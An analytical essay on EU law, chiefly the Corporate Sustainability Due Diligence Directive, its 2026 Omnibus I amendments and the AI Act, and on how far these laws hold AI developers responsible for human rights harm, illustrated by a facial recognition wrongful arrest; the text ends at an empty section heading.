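# Should the EU's Due Diligence Directive and AI Act Impose Human Rights Duties on AI Developers?

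## Human rights due diligence and who counts as an AI developer

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, remedying and reporting on harm to people's rights connected with its business. The idea comes from a non-binding 2011 United Nations standard. Two European Union laws from 2024 require something similar of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive governs the conduct of very large companies, and the AI Act governs AI systems and models as products. EU lawmakers amended both in 2026, cutting back the directive and delaying parts of the AI Act. Industry, NGOs and the political groups of the European Parliament still disagree about how far either law should hold AI developers responsible for how others use their products.

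On 8 January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours. In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth traced the arrest to software that compares pictures of suspects with about 19 million police mugshots. The German company Cognitec supplied the algorithm, and the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) bought it. Police forces use it to run about 25,000 searches a month. At certain settings, the algorithm's false match rate was 5.5% for Black faces and 4.0% for Asian faces, compared with 0.04% for white faces.

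Several organisations could have caught this earlier. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, but the Home Office kept using the old one, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Police forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and they lobbied successfully for the biased one, as Liberty Investigates found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Thames Valley Police, who investigated the burglary, deny that the arrest was unlawful and attribute it to officers' own visual comparison after the software had found a match. Choudhury is seeking damages from the police, not from Cognitec. Doughty Street Chambers lists his claims in *Automated facial recognition software* as false imprisonment and breaches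 of data protection, privacy and equality law. A court can decide who wronged him in January, but due diligence concerns which of these organisations had to look for the harm before it happened and what each should have done on finding it.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in June 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should be able to get a remedy.

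A company meets its share of the responsibility for human rights through due diligence, which has four parts. The company assesses the actual and potential effects of its business on people's rights. It builds the findings into its decisions and budgets and acts on them. It tracks whether the action worked, and it tells outsiders what it has done. The work should begin as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk. The company should repeat the assessment before a product launch and at intervals afterwards. Unlike ordinary risk management, human rights due diligence is about risks to other people, so a company that looks only for lawsuits and bad publicity has not done it.

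The Principles cover the whole value chain, including how products are used. A company's "business relationships" include its partners, everyone in its value chain and any public body directly linked to its products, such as a police force that runs its software. In a note to the European Commission, which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OHCHR recommendations to EU Commission on mandatory due diligence*, the UN human rights office also argued that due diligence should cover the entire chain, both upstream and downstream. A company with many customers may start with the areas where the risk to people is greatest rather than examine every customer.

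The Principles create no new obligations under international law, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them. States remain free to legislate, and the United Nations recommends that they consider a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures. The UN human rights office has since gone further on AI. It concluded in a 2026 report, which CADE summarises in *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, that states must regulate private companies across the AI value chain, including both developers and deployers.

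### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on its part in it. A company that causes the harm should stop it. A company that contributes should end its own contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change another organisation's wrongful practices, to reduce whatever harm remains. If a company has done neither but its product is directly linked to the harm through a customer or supplier, it should use what leverage it has and try to gain more. If it can't gain enough, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would also hurt people.

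The United Nations expects a company to help repair harm that it caused or contributed to. If the company is only linked to the harm, it is expected to press others to act, but not to repair the harm itself.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, applies the distinction to AI in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which follows the UN's approach. In the guidance's example of causing harm, a company trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and the model leaks that data in its answers. The company both built and runs the model, so no one else caused the harm.

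The OECD's example of contribution is closer to the disputed cases. A developer sells a system that monitors workers and flags, among other things, frequent negative remarks about their employer. The buyer, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting, uses the output when deciding to dismiss workers it believes are organising a union. The OECD counts the developer as a contributor because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely. In a second version of the example, an academic institution gets the same system for a study of productivity but also uses it on its own staff without their consent. Here the developer did not substantially facilitate the harm, because neither the stated use nor the customer gave reason to expect it.

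The OECD's example of linkage involves a supplier. A company developing a skin cancer detector buys a dataset from a firm whose workers are harmed by labeling graphic images and get no mental health support. The developer is linked to that harm. If it keeps buying from the firm and does nothing about the harm, its linkage may become contribution over time.

By these tests Cognitec is at least linked to Choudhury's arrest, since its product made the match. Whether it contributed to the arrest is harder to settle. The software was meant to identify suspects, and Biometric Update recounts that by 2020 the biometrics industry already knew error rates differed between groups of people. But newer versions existed, and the customers stayed with the old one. The OECD requires a contribution to be "substantial", and reasonable people could disagree about whether Cognitec's was. That ambiguity is a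 bigger problem in a statute that carries penalties than in voluntary guidance.

### Developers, providers and deployers

An AI developer is a company that builds AI models or systems and supplies them to others, as Cognitec and OpenAI do. The AI Act uses a slightly different category, the *provider*, which is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A recruitment company that pays a contractor to write a CV-sorting program and sells it under its own brand is the provider, even if it wrote none of the code.

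A *deployer* under the AI Act is a person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", other than for private purposes. A bank that scores loan applicants with a system it bought is a deployer. The term can be confusing because AI companies commonly say they are "deploying" a model when they release it. The OECD also uses "deployment" to mean release, and notes that the Act's deployers correspond to what it calls users.

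*Upstream* is what goes into making a product or service, and *downstream* is what happens once it leaves the company. For the developer of the bank's scoring system, the firm that labelled the training data is upstream, and the bank and its rejected applicants are downstream. The OECD similarly sorts companies into those that supply inputs (data, computing power, capital), those that design, build, release and operate AI systems, and those that use them. It notes that these groups overlap. BSR, a consultancy on sustainable business, gives the example of OpenAI, which is a supplier, a developer of foundation models (large general models on which others build) and a deployer.

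In the UN's view, each company has its own responsibility to respect human rights, and a developer's does not pass to the buyer with the product. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that businesses must respect human rights even when they use AI that somebody else developed, and it applies the same responsibility to every other stage of a system's life. There is also a practical reason to start with developers. In papers that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre introduces in *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the UN's B-Tech project on technology companies argues that thorough due diligence by the companies that build foundation models gives everyone further down the chain a basis for managing risk. A bank, for example, can test a model on its own applicants but can hardly find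 out for itself what went into the training data.

### The six steps for a developer

The OECD divides due diligence into six steps, compared with the UN's four parts, because the OECD also includes the company's policy at the start and remedy at the end.

The first step is to build human rights into the company's policies and management. A developer makes the board and named senior managers responsible for human rights, sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and passes its expectations on to the resellers who deal with the final customer.

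Next, the developer identifies the risks. It keeps a register of its systems and considers what each one does, who will use it and where. This includes both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Since nobody can investigate every sale, the OECD suggests setting criteria for which sales need closer review before approval, and designing sales bonuses that don't reward staff for ignoring risks. If the developer can't address every risk at once, it ranks them by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. The ranking matters most for general-purpose models, which thousands of customers may use for thousands of different purposes.

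The third step is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. Before release, a developer can check the quality of training data, attack the system to find its weaknesses, or release it in stages. It can also refuse certain customers or forbid certain uses. After the sale, the developer still has some influence over a customer who depends on its updates, support or servers, and the OECD suggests withholding these where necessary. This works far less well for a model that anyone can download, and the OECD acknowledges that licence terms may be difficult to enforce for fully open systems.

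The developer then tracks results by monitoring how the system performs in real use and recording incidents. It publishes its findings, including which uses the system is unsuitable for. Finally, if the developer caused or contributed to harm, it helps repair that harm, for example by paying compensation, apologizing or shutting the system down.

The OECD doesn't expect any company to adopt all of these suggestions. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch speaks for a network of NGOs that had lobbied for a stronger text. It finds the guidance useful but is disappointed that it doesn't identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD deliberately left those risks out so that the guidance would not become outdated. As a result, the guidance does little to make developers recognize risks they would rather not find.

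### The two EU laws and how the EU makes law

The due diligence directive, Directive (EU) 2024/1760, imposes a duty of conduct on the company as a whole. Whatever it sells, a company large enough to be covered must look for harm to human rights and the environment in its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", a term that excludes most of what customers do with a product. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates particular systems and models. It bans some uses and sets safeguards for high-risk ones such as credit scoring and hiring, with separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Because the Act governs the EU market, it largely does not apply outside it, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights criticises it for letting companies export systems that are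 banned in the EU.

The OECD has matched its six steps to provisions of both laws as they stood in 2024. It warns that the provisions are related but not equivalent.

| Step | Due diligence directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and management | Article 7 | Articles 9 and 17 |
| Identifying harm | Articles 8 and 9 | Articles 9 and 55 |
| Stopping and preventing it | Articles 10 and 11 | Articles 9, 50 and 55 |
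| Tracking results | Articles 14 and 15 | Articles 9, 55, 60 and 72 |
| Communicating | Article 16 | Articles 13, 53 and 55 |
| Remedy | Article 12 | none listed |

The empty cell is consistent with how the two kinds of rules are designed. Product rules aim mainly to keep unsafe products off the market, while due diligence also covers what a company owes to people it has already harmed.

Both laws, and the later amendments to them, went through the same procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each settle on their own version. Negotiators for the two then work out a compromise with the Commission's help, usually in closed meetings called trilogues, and both institutions must approve the same wording. A regulation such as the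 AI Act then applies directly throughout the EU, while a directive must be written into each country's national law, a step called transposition.

Members of the Parliament sit in political groups, not by country. From left to right, the groups in the Parliament elected in 2024 are The Left, the Greens/European Free Alliance, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew Europe, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The previous Parliament, which passed the two laws of 2024, had only one group to the right of the ECR, Identity and Democracy. The EPP is the largest group, and since the 2024 election it has been able to build a majority either with S&D and Renew Europe or with the groups to its right.

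## How far the 2024 due diligence directive reaches the use of AI

If the due diligence directive had applied to Cognitec, it would have required the company to look into its suppliers' working conditions, but probably not into what British police did with its software. Choices the EU institutions made between 2022 and 2024 left the customer out of the directive's "chain of activities".

### The negotiation over use, 2022–2024

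The Commission proposed the directive in February 2022. The human rights federation FIDH, in *Downstream value chain in the European directive on due diligence for companies* (2023), compared the proposal with the later positions of the Council and the Parliament. The Commission's version covered the entire value chain, which FIDH defines to include the use, resale and end of life of a product, but only for "established business relationships", meaning lasting ones. FIDH feared that companies would use short, informal contracts to escape the duty. Privacy International, an NGO that works on surveillance, also objected to the "established" test. It added that the draft did not treat surveillance technology as a "high-impact" sector, and that many surveillance companies from outside the EU would escape the duty altogether.

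The Council (in December 2022) and the Parliament (in 2023) each replaced the "established" test with a list of covered activities, and neither list included use.

| | Commission, 2022 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, transport, storage | yes | yes | yes | yes, if done for the company or on its behalf |
| Sale | yes | not named | yes | not named |
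| Services to customers | yes | no | yes | no |
| Use | yes | not named | not named | not named |
| Disposal | yes | yes | yes | not named |
| Whose activities count | established relationships | business partners | entities involved | business partners |

In December 2023, as the trilogues neared their end, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) asked the negotiators for full downstream coverage of technology. It blamed the narrowing of that coverage "especially" on the Council. That is fair for sales and services, where the Parliament had wanted broader coverage and lost. But the Parliament had already given way on use, which neither institution's position mentioned by then, so on this point the Centre was asking for something that only the Commission had proposed.

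### What Article 3(1)(g) covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) defines a company's "chain of activities" more broadly upstream than downstream. The upstream part covers whatever business partners do towards the company's goods or services, from extracting raw materials to "the development of the product or the service". The downstream part covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product, and only where a business partner does this "for the company or on behalf of the company".

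The directive therefore covers other firms' work in developing a service, but not what happens once a customer receives it. Its definition of a business partner includes anyone "to which the company provides services pursuant to point (g)", yet point (g) does not cover services to customers. The phrase looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

The directive also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of export-controlled products from the chain once the authorities approve the export. These products are mainly weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They are probably excluded because a licensing authority has already considered the risk. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had asked the negotiators to keep these products in, because companies and their downstream partners too often evade export controls. The exclusion is awkward for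 AI because surveillance tools are among the products most likely to need a licence and among the most dangerous in the wrong hands.

One of FIDH's own cases shows what the final text leaves out. In 2021 Airbus won contracts to provide aerial surveillance over the Mediterranean for Frontex, the EU's border agency. Critics accuse Frontex of using surveillance to help intercept migrants, whom the Libyan authorities then return to Libya, where they face torture and inhumane detention. The alleged harm comes from how Frontex uses a service that Airbus supplies, and the directive's "chain of activities" covers neither the service nor its use.

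### A developer, its labellers, its reseller and a police force

Suppose a developer large enough to fall under the directive pays a contractor to label its training data, sells a software package through a reseller, and gives a foreign police force online access to its model.

The labellers are upstream, and the directive covers them. The developer must look for abuses such as unsafe conditions or pay below a living wage, even if the contractor has passed the work to a subcontractor, because indirect business partners count too. If it finds a problem, it must take appropriate measures, which may include seeking contractual assurances or changing its own purchasing practices if, for example, its deadlines keep people working through the night. As a last resort, it suspends the relationship. In its analysis of the directive, BSR names data enrichment workers and content moderators as groups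 known to be vulnerable. Further up the chain, it points to cobalt and lithium from countries with high human rights risks, and to forced or child labour in electronics. The directive could change a good deal upstream because, according to BSR, technology companies' human rights work has so far generally concentrated on their products rather than the rest of the value chain.

A reseller distributes the developer's software, and if it sells as the developer's agent, it clearly acts on the developer's behalf. The wording is less clear for the many resellers that buy licences and sell them on their own account. The Commission seems to lean towards including them. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes FAQs on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, the Commission's example of a downstream partner is a retail store that sells a manufacturer's clothes to consumers,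 and shops usually own their stock. Even if these resellers are included, the chain ends with them, so it covers how they treat their staff but not what their customers do with the software.

The police force is outside the chain whether online access to a model counts as a product or a service. If it is a service, the downstream part of the definition does not cover it. If it is a product, no business partner distributes it, because the developer supplies the police directly from its own servers. The classification matters when an intermediary, such as a cloud company, resells the access, because the resale would be in the chain only if the access is a product.

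The directive defines neither "product" nor "service". The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, but the directive does not use that act's definitions, and its phrase "transport and storage" suggests physical goods. A court could decide either way on whether an AI system is a product. Until then, a company that wants to do less due diligence has some reason to sell access to its system instead of copies.

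### Which rights count

A harm must also affect a right that the directive protects. The Annex lists, among others, the rights to life, to liberty and security, to privacy and reputation, to decent working conditions and to join a union, along with several rights of children. It prohibits unequal treatment only in employment, so a hiring system that marks down women would affect a listed right, but a credit-scoring system that marks down an ethnic minority would not, at least under that prohibition.

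Unlisted rights can still qualify under Article 3(1)(c). The right must appear in one of the instruments that the Annex names, which are the two main UN human rights covenants, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the core conventions of the International Labour Organization. Three conditions then apply:

- a company must be capable of abusing the right;
- the abuse must directly impair a legal interest that those instruments protect;
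- the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk, given its business, its sector and where it operates.

Freedom of expression, the right to a fair trial and general equality before the law all appear in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the directive could cover all three. The case is stronger for freedom of expression than for fair trial, because a platform that deletes lawful posts can plausibly abuse freedom of expression by itself, whereas courts conduct trials, and the maker of a forensic tool could reply that it has no power to deny anyone a fair one. The foreseeability condition also favours developers of general-purpose models over those who build a tool for one obvious purpose. The directive's list of instruments omits the UN conventions on racial discrimination and on discrimination against women, which is a strange gap for a law that might apply to face recognition.

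Alvi Choudhury's ten hours in custody would engage the right to liberty, which the Annex lists. The higher error rates for Black and Asian faces would have to qualify as an unlisted harm. The main obstacle to applying the directive is that the software was being used by the police, who are not a partner in Cognitec's chain of activities. Foreseeability would be a lesser obstacle, since the biometrics industry knew by 2020 that error rates differed in this way.

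The European Commission's *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Frequently asked questions* (July 2024) says that the directive covers "specific human rights" from the conventions in the Annex, which could suggest that the list is closed. But in the questionnaire for its 2026 consultation on guidelines, the Commission explains that unlisted rights also count if the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk, and gives certain rights of the child as an example. The German Bar Association reproduces the questionnaire in *Position Paper No. 49/2026* (2026).

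### Are design and sales decisions "own operations"?

The directive may also reach the use of AI through a developer's own operations, such as designing a model and choosing whom to sell it to. The limits in Article 3(1)(g) apply to business partners, not to a company's own operations.

BSR cites Commission guidance for the rule on distributors and reads the directive as also covering the effects of products and services "connected to a company's own operations". Its examples include how a developer designs an AI system to deal with biased results or breaches of privacy, and the sale of surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution.

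Several provisions support BSR. Article 8 requires companies to identify harm "arising from their own operations", wherever it occurs. Article 10(2)(d) requires them, where relevant, to change their "design and distribution practices" to prevent harm. Companies must also consult stakeholders. The definition of stakeholders, as amended in 2026, includes people whose rights the company's "products, services and operations" could directly affect. It would be odd to require a company to consult these people about its products but allow it to ignore what they say.

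A less obvious argument that the directive reaches the use of AI rests on Article 10(1). To choose the right measures, a company must consider whether the harm would be caused by the company alone, by the company jointly with a business partner, or only by a business partner "in the chain of activities". The clause on joint harm omits the quoted words. A police force with a contract for the developer's model fits the definition of a business partner, so it and the developer could perhaps cause harm jointly under that clause, even though police work is outside the chain.

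None of this is conclusive. A design choice can also harm people upstream, for instance by requiring a mineral that children mine, so the reference to design makes sense even if the directive leaves customers out. A definition of whom to consult does not settle which harms a company must look for.

The main objection to this reading is that it could restore what lawmakers removed. Nearly every harm from using a product can be traced to somebody's decision to make or sell it. If that decision were enough to bring the harm under the directive, the restriction to distribution, transport and storage would achieve very little. A bank's decision to lend is as much its own operation as a developer's decision to sell, yet the European Commission states in its FAQ that the directive excludes financial services to clients. The exclusion of licensed exports would also be odd, because it would exempt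 a distributor's handling of an approved product but not the manufacturer's decision to sell it.

BSR's reading is more convincing for design than for sales. When a model's error rate is 100 times higher for one group than for another, the fault exists before any customer uses the model, and the developer can measure it in-house. Requiring the developer to test for the fault and fix it does not make the developer responsible for policing. The decision to sell to a particular police force is harder to separate from what that force does next, which lawmakers removed from the directive. Online access is a partial exception, because the developer runs the model on its own servers every time the police use it, so supplying the answers is part of its own operations. Online access may therefore be both the kind of sale that the chain of activities misses most completely and the kind that the own-operations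 reading covers best.

### The 2026 consultation on guidelines

The Commission could take a position on this in the guidelines it is preparing. It opened a public consultation on 12 June 2026 and plans to publish a communication in the first quarter of 2027, according to Agence Europe's *Due diligence* (2026).

BusinessEurope, the European federation of national business associations, wants the guidelines to be non-binding and not to expand the directive's scope or extend its "practical reach" (*A reduction program with a clear target*, 2026). It fears that supervisors and courts will turn even examples into standards, so it would presumably resist one that treats AI design as part of a company's own operations.

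The German Bar Association asked the Commission to "refrain from expanding" the directive's requirements, partly to protect its own members. Companies have begun to require law firms by contract to vet their clients, and often expect them to turn away those who might harm human rights. The association wants separate model contract clauses that exempt lawyers from this, and it points out that the directive does not cover downstream services. An AI developer that sells access to a model could make the same argument. The complaint also shows that large companies may use contracts to require more of their suppliers than the law requires of anyone.

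On the other side, Human Rights Watch, in *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026), announced that it had filed a submission in July. The Resource Centre, now the Business and Human Rights Centre, made more specific requests in *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) Guidelines* (2026). It asked for due diligence to inform a company's policies on products, services, sales and marketing, and for the guidelines to give examples of harm to freedom of expression and association, including from surveillance technology. Sales and marketing are a company's own activities, so these requests fit BSR's reading without depending on a wider chain of activities.

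Guidelines can't change the definition in Article 3(1)(g), and some NGO lawyers accept that it leaves a gap. In *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*, Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the definition could leave significant harm from the use, sale and disposal of products unaddressed. They advise the national governments that must now transpose the directive. Article 4 gives these governments some freedom to adopt more specific rules, "including by regulating specific products, services or situations", which seems to permit a national duty on, say, sellers of surveillance software.

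### Should the duty extend to use?

The NGOs' best argument is that a mostly upstream duty suits some industries much better than others. A clothing company's worst problems are likely to be in its suppliers' factories. FIDH argues that the damage from surveillance technology, mining machinery, arms and pesticides is more severe downstream. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre made the same point about technology in general and called it a matter of fair competition, since the directive makes some companies address their gravest risks and lets others ignore theirs. Much of AI belongs in the second group, because a developer could treat its data labellers impeccably and comply with the directive throughout its chain of activities while selling to a secret police force.

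BusinessEurope objects that companies often have limited visibility and influence beyond their own operations, and that many must decide on incomplete information. Most of its examples concern suppliers several tiers away, where the objection is a good one, but it is weaker for AI developers and their customers. The Resource Centre's letter noted that technology companies stay in contact with buyers for years through updates and security fixes. FIDH reports that some companies already screen sales by product, purpose, customer and country, and that contracts can restrict use. The objection is almost as strong for models that anyone can download as it is for distant suppliers.

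A second worry is that responsibility for use has no clear limit. BusinessEurope warns against "unrealistic expectations in the ability of companies to solve all problems". FIDH replies that due diligence standards already contain limits that prevent unlimited liability. Under the directive, companies need only take measures "reasonably available" to them, given their influence over the partner concerned, and may deal with the most severe and likely harms first. These limits would work for use as they do for supply.

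The Resource Centre weakened its case by asking for coverage of design, marketing, sale, use and disposal "by themselves or others", partly to prevent harms that nobody has yet imagined. A regulator can hardly penalise a company for failing to foresee those. Its example of spyware was much stronger. The known potential targets include at least 14 world leaders, and sellers had little obligation to check how repeat customers were using the product. Sellers could meet a duty to investigate such customers without predicting how technology will develop.

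The remaining objection is duplication. Companies already face data protection law, the AI Act and various sectoral rules, and BusinessEurope wants them to be able to reuse work done under one law for another and to avoid double penalties. The Resource Centre did not object to reuse, and suggested in 2023 that companies consolidate their reporting. It also argued that the laws complement each other, because the AI Act leaves gaps in accountability and remedy, especially for people outside the EU. Where the directive conflicts with another EU law that has the same aims and imposes more extensive or more specific obligations, the other law prevails. Overlap can therefore be handled by coordinating paperwork, and is a rather poor reason to leave the foreign police force's victims without any law that applies to the developer.

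Article 3(1)(g) came through the amendments of 2026 unchanged. The Commission must report by 26 July 2031 on whether the definition needs revision.

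## The 2025–2026 cuts to the directive and which AI developers remain covered

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, sharply reduced the number of companies that the due diligence directive requires to examine their chain of activities. It also loosened the requirements for how companies search for harm and deleted the EU-wide rule on compensation. The due diligence directive still covers the largest American AI developers, but almost certainly not Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer.

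### The new size thresholds

Under the 2024 text, an EU company was covered if it had more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. Those thresholds are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. For a company from outside the EU, only turnover inside the EU counts, and that threshold has also risen from €450 million to €1.5 billion. A parent company whose group passes the thresholds is covered even if the parent alone does not.

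A company is covered only if it meets its test in two consecutive financial years. For non-EU companies, the test is based on the financial year before the most recent one. The rules apply from 26 July 2029, so for an American developer whose financial year is the calendar year, the first years that count are probably 2026 and 2027.

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, counts 2,907 companies above the new thresholds. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* (2026) reports that they belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them headquartered outside the EU, and puts the reduction in scope at 70%. The German government expects the new thresholds to cover about 150 companies based in Germany. Brunk's *Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive* (2026) notes that Germany's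 own supply chain act covers about 5,000.

### Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral

Few AI developers publish their EU revenue, but dividing €1.5 billion by a company's total revenue gives the share it must earn in the EU to be covered. Microsoft and Google each take in hundreds of billions a year. A company with €250 billion in revenue would need to earn only 0.6% of it in the EU, so there is no real doubt that both are covered. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is covered as part of the group.

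Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a November 2026 securities filing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The growth rates in that article imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the total for the year will be about $50 billion. Anthropic would then pass the threshold if roughly 3.5% of that came from the EU. OpenAI would need a 10% EU share if its total revenue were €15 billion, or 5% if it were €30 billion. Both companies are very likely covered, provided their European sales hold up in 2027.

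Mistral has to meet both tests for EU companies, 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion of turnover, and the employee test is the harder one. A company exactly at both thresholds has €300,000 of turnover per employee. A successful model developer can have far more than that, so it may pass the turnover threshold long before the employee one. A French developer with 1,000 staff and €1.6 billion of EU sales is therefore not covered. An American developer with the same figures is, because the employee test applies only to EU companies.

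Omnibus I justifies the higher thresholds partly on the ground that the largest companies have the most influence over their value chains, the greatest impact on human rights and the most resources. This reasoning is plausible for general-purpose models but much less so for surveillance technology, where a small specialist can do serious harm with a few customers. Cognitec, whose algorithm led British police to Alvi Choudhury, is almost certainly far too small to be covered.

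The directive may still affect a smaller developer through its customers. If a bank above the thresholds builds Mistral's model into its lending service, Mistral is arguably one of the bank's upstream business partners, and the bank would have to consider harm in Mistral's development work, including how Mistral's contractors treat data labellers. How much information the bank may request from Mistral about this is a separate question.

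### What a covered developer must still do

Companies now search for harm in two stages. A company first carries out a "scoping exercise" to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It must rely solely on reasonably available information, which generally means it cannot question business partners. It then examines those areas in depth. At this stage it may ask partners for information, but only for what it needs, and it may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the information another way.

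When a developer has a long chain of labelling contractors, which ones it examines depends largely on what journalists, unions and NGOs have already published. Reports of abuse at a contractor in Nairobi would direct the scoping exercise there. The developer could miss a contractor nobody has written about, and it would face no penalty under the directive if it had followed the procedure correctly. The complaints procedure partly remedies this, because the developer must treat harm raised in a well-founded complaint as identified and act on it.

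The Commission had proposed concentrating due diligence on direct suppliers, which would have suited any developer that hires labellers through an intermediary, but the final text kept indirect partners in scope. The amendments did remove the duty to end a business relationship as a last resort, leaving only suspension. Companies must check at least every five years whether their measures work, which is a long interval in AI, although a significant change or a new risk triggers an earlier check. Schönfelder and Streibelt (2025), lawyers who work with the directive, still think its core has survived. In *Only Half Thrown Under the Bus*, they call its due diligence obligations strong and regard the loss of covered companies as the most critical damage.

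Omnibus I also lowered the maximum fine to 3% of worldwide turnover in every country. The 2024 text had required each country to set its maximum at 5% or more. The new maximum is €45 million for a company with a turnover of €1.5 billion and €7.5 billion for one with €250 billion, so it could still deter the largest developers if a supervisor were willing to impose fines close to it.

### Civil liability after the deletion of Article 29(1)

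Article 29(1) would have let victims claim compensation on the same basic terms throughout the EU. A company would have been liable if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end a harm and someone suffered damage as a result, but not if its business partners alone caused the damage. Omnibus I deleted this rule, along with victims' right to authorise a union or NGO to sue for them. EAPIL's *How Omnibus Risks Opening a Major Gap in the Enforcement* (2025) noted that the Commission's proposal would remove this right.

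A third deletion matters especially to workers outside Europe. Courts in the EU usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so a Kenyan labeller who sued a developer in Europe would ordinarily have to rely on Kenyan law. The 2024 text made the directive's liability rules apply even in such cases. With that requirement deleted, each member state may decide whether its own liability rules do the same.

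Where national law makes a company liable, victims are still entitled to full compensation and have at least five years to sue, and courts can order the company to disclose evidence. Disclosure would be particularly useful against an AI developer, which holds the test results and the records of its training data.

The Commission wanted to limit companies' legal risks by leaving fault and causation to national law. But in a staff paper that Brunk quotes, it conceded that the overall effect depends on whether risks rise in countries whose law is more favourable to victims. Van Calster (2025) objects in *How the Omnibus creates uncertainty on civil liability for companies* that companies also lose predictability.

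Lawyers disagree about whether governments must still provide some form of civil liability. Most commentators think not, because what is left of Article 29 applies only "where a company is held liable pursuant to national law". A minority think governments must, because the directive still refers to civil liability in several other articles and, under the preamble to Omnibus I, national law is expected to give victims an effective remedy. Brunk, in an opinion written for Oxfam Germany, finds the minority more convincing but thinks only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The conditional wording seems to me hard to reconcile with a duty to provide civil liability, so a government that wants to do nothing has a respectable argument.

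Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that governments should introduce liability even if EU law does not require it, because private claims have advantages as a means of enforcement. Rühl adds that governments should ensure victims can pursue these claims effectively in European courts. Luxembourg already faces this question because it has no specific liability rules for such cases. Tageblatt's *Gutachten warnt vor Rechtsvakuum bei Unternehmenshaftung in Luxemburg* (2026) reports that a legal opinion there warns of a legal vacuum.

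The main doubt about Rühl's proposal is whether many victims would sue. The German law professor Gerhard Wagner, whom Brunk cites, thinks it unrealistic to expect exploited workers in Asia to overcome the cost, the lack of information and the psychological barriers. The problem is worse with AI, because the people best placed to sue in Europe are those whom an AI system has harmed there, and the directive mostly doesn't cover the use of AI. The labellers it does protect are often poor and far away. Public supervisors can order a company to remedy harm that it caused or jointly caused, but they also have little power to investigate abroad. These limits are a reason to have both public supervision and civil claims, and to let unions and NGOs bring the claims.

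### What Article 4 leaves to member states

Article 4 prevents governments from making the directive's core rules stricter or more lenient when they write it into national law. These rules cover how companies identify, rank, prevent and end harm, handle complaints, monitor their work and report on it. Governments have more freedom over company policy, suspension of business relationships, remedy, consultation and enforcement, including civil liability.

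The size thresholds are not on the list of fixed provisions either. Van den Berghe and colleagues recommend that governments cover more companies, and a French law that did so could include Mistral. But Omnibus I also expressly allows countries with older due diligence laws to narrow them to the directive's scope.

A government that wanted to impose a special duty on AI would need to use Article 4's exception for specific products, services or situations. The preamble to Omnibus I says the exception matters for "emerging specific risks", a description that fits AI well, but that rules on due diligence "in an entire sector" do not qualify. A law requiring anyone who sells face recognition to police forces to investigate how the police use it would easily fit the exception, while a law requiring due diligence from all AI developers would look like regulation of a sector. A law covering general-purpose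 models would fall between the two, because these models are one kind of product but also make up most of an industry.

The preamble is inconsistent on this point, because it also lists national rules on "specific sectors of activity" as allowed. A national duty would also have to be compatible with the AI Act, which limits the restrictions that individual countries can place on AI systems. The safest national law would therefore be narrow and tied to a named product and a known harm.

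### How the Parliament voted

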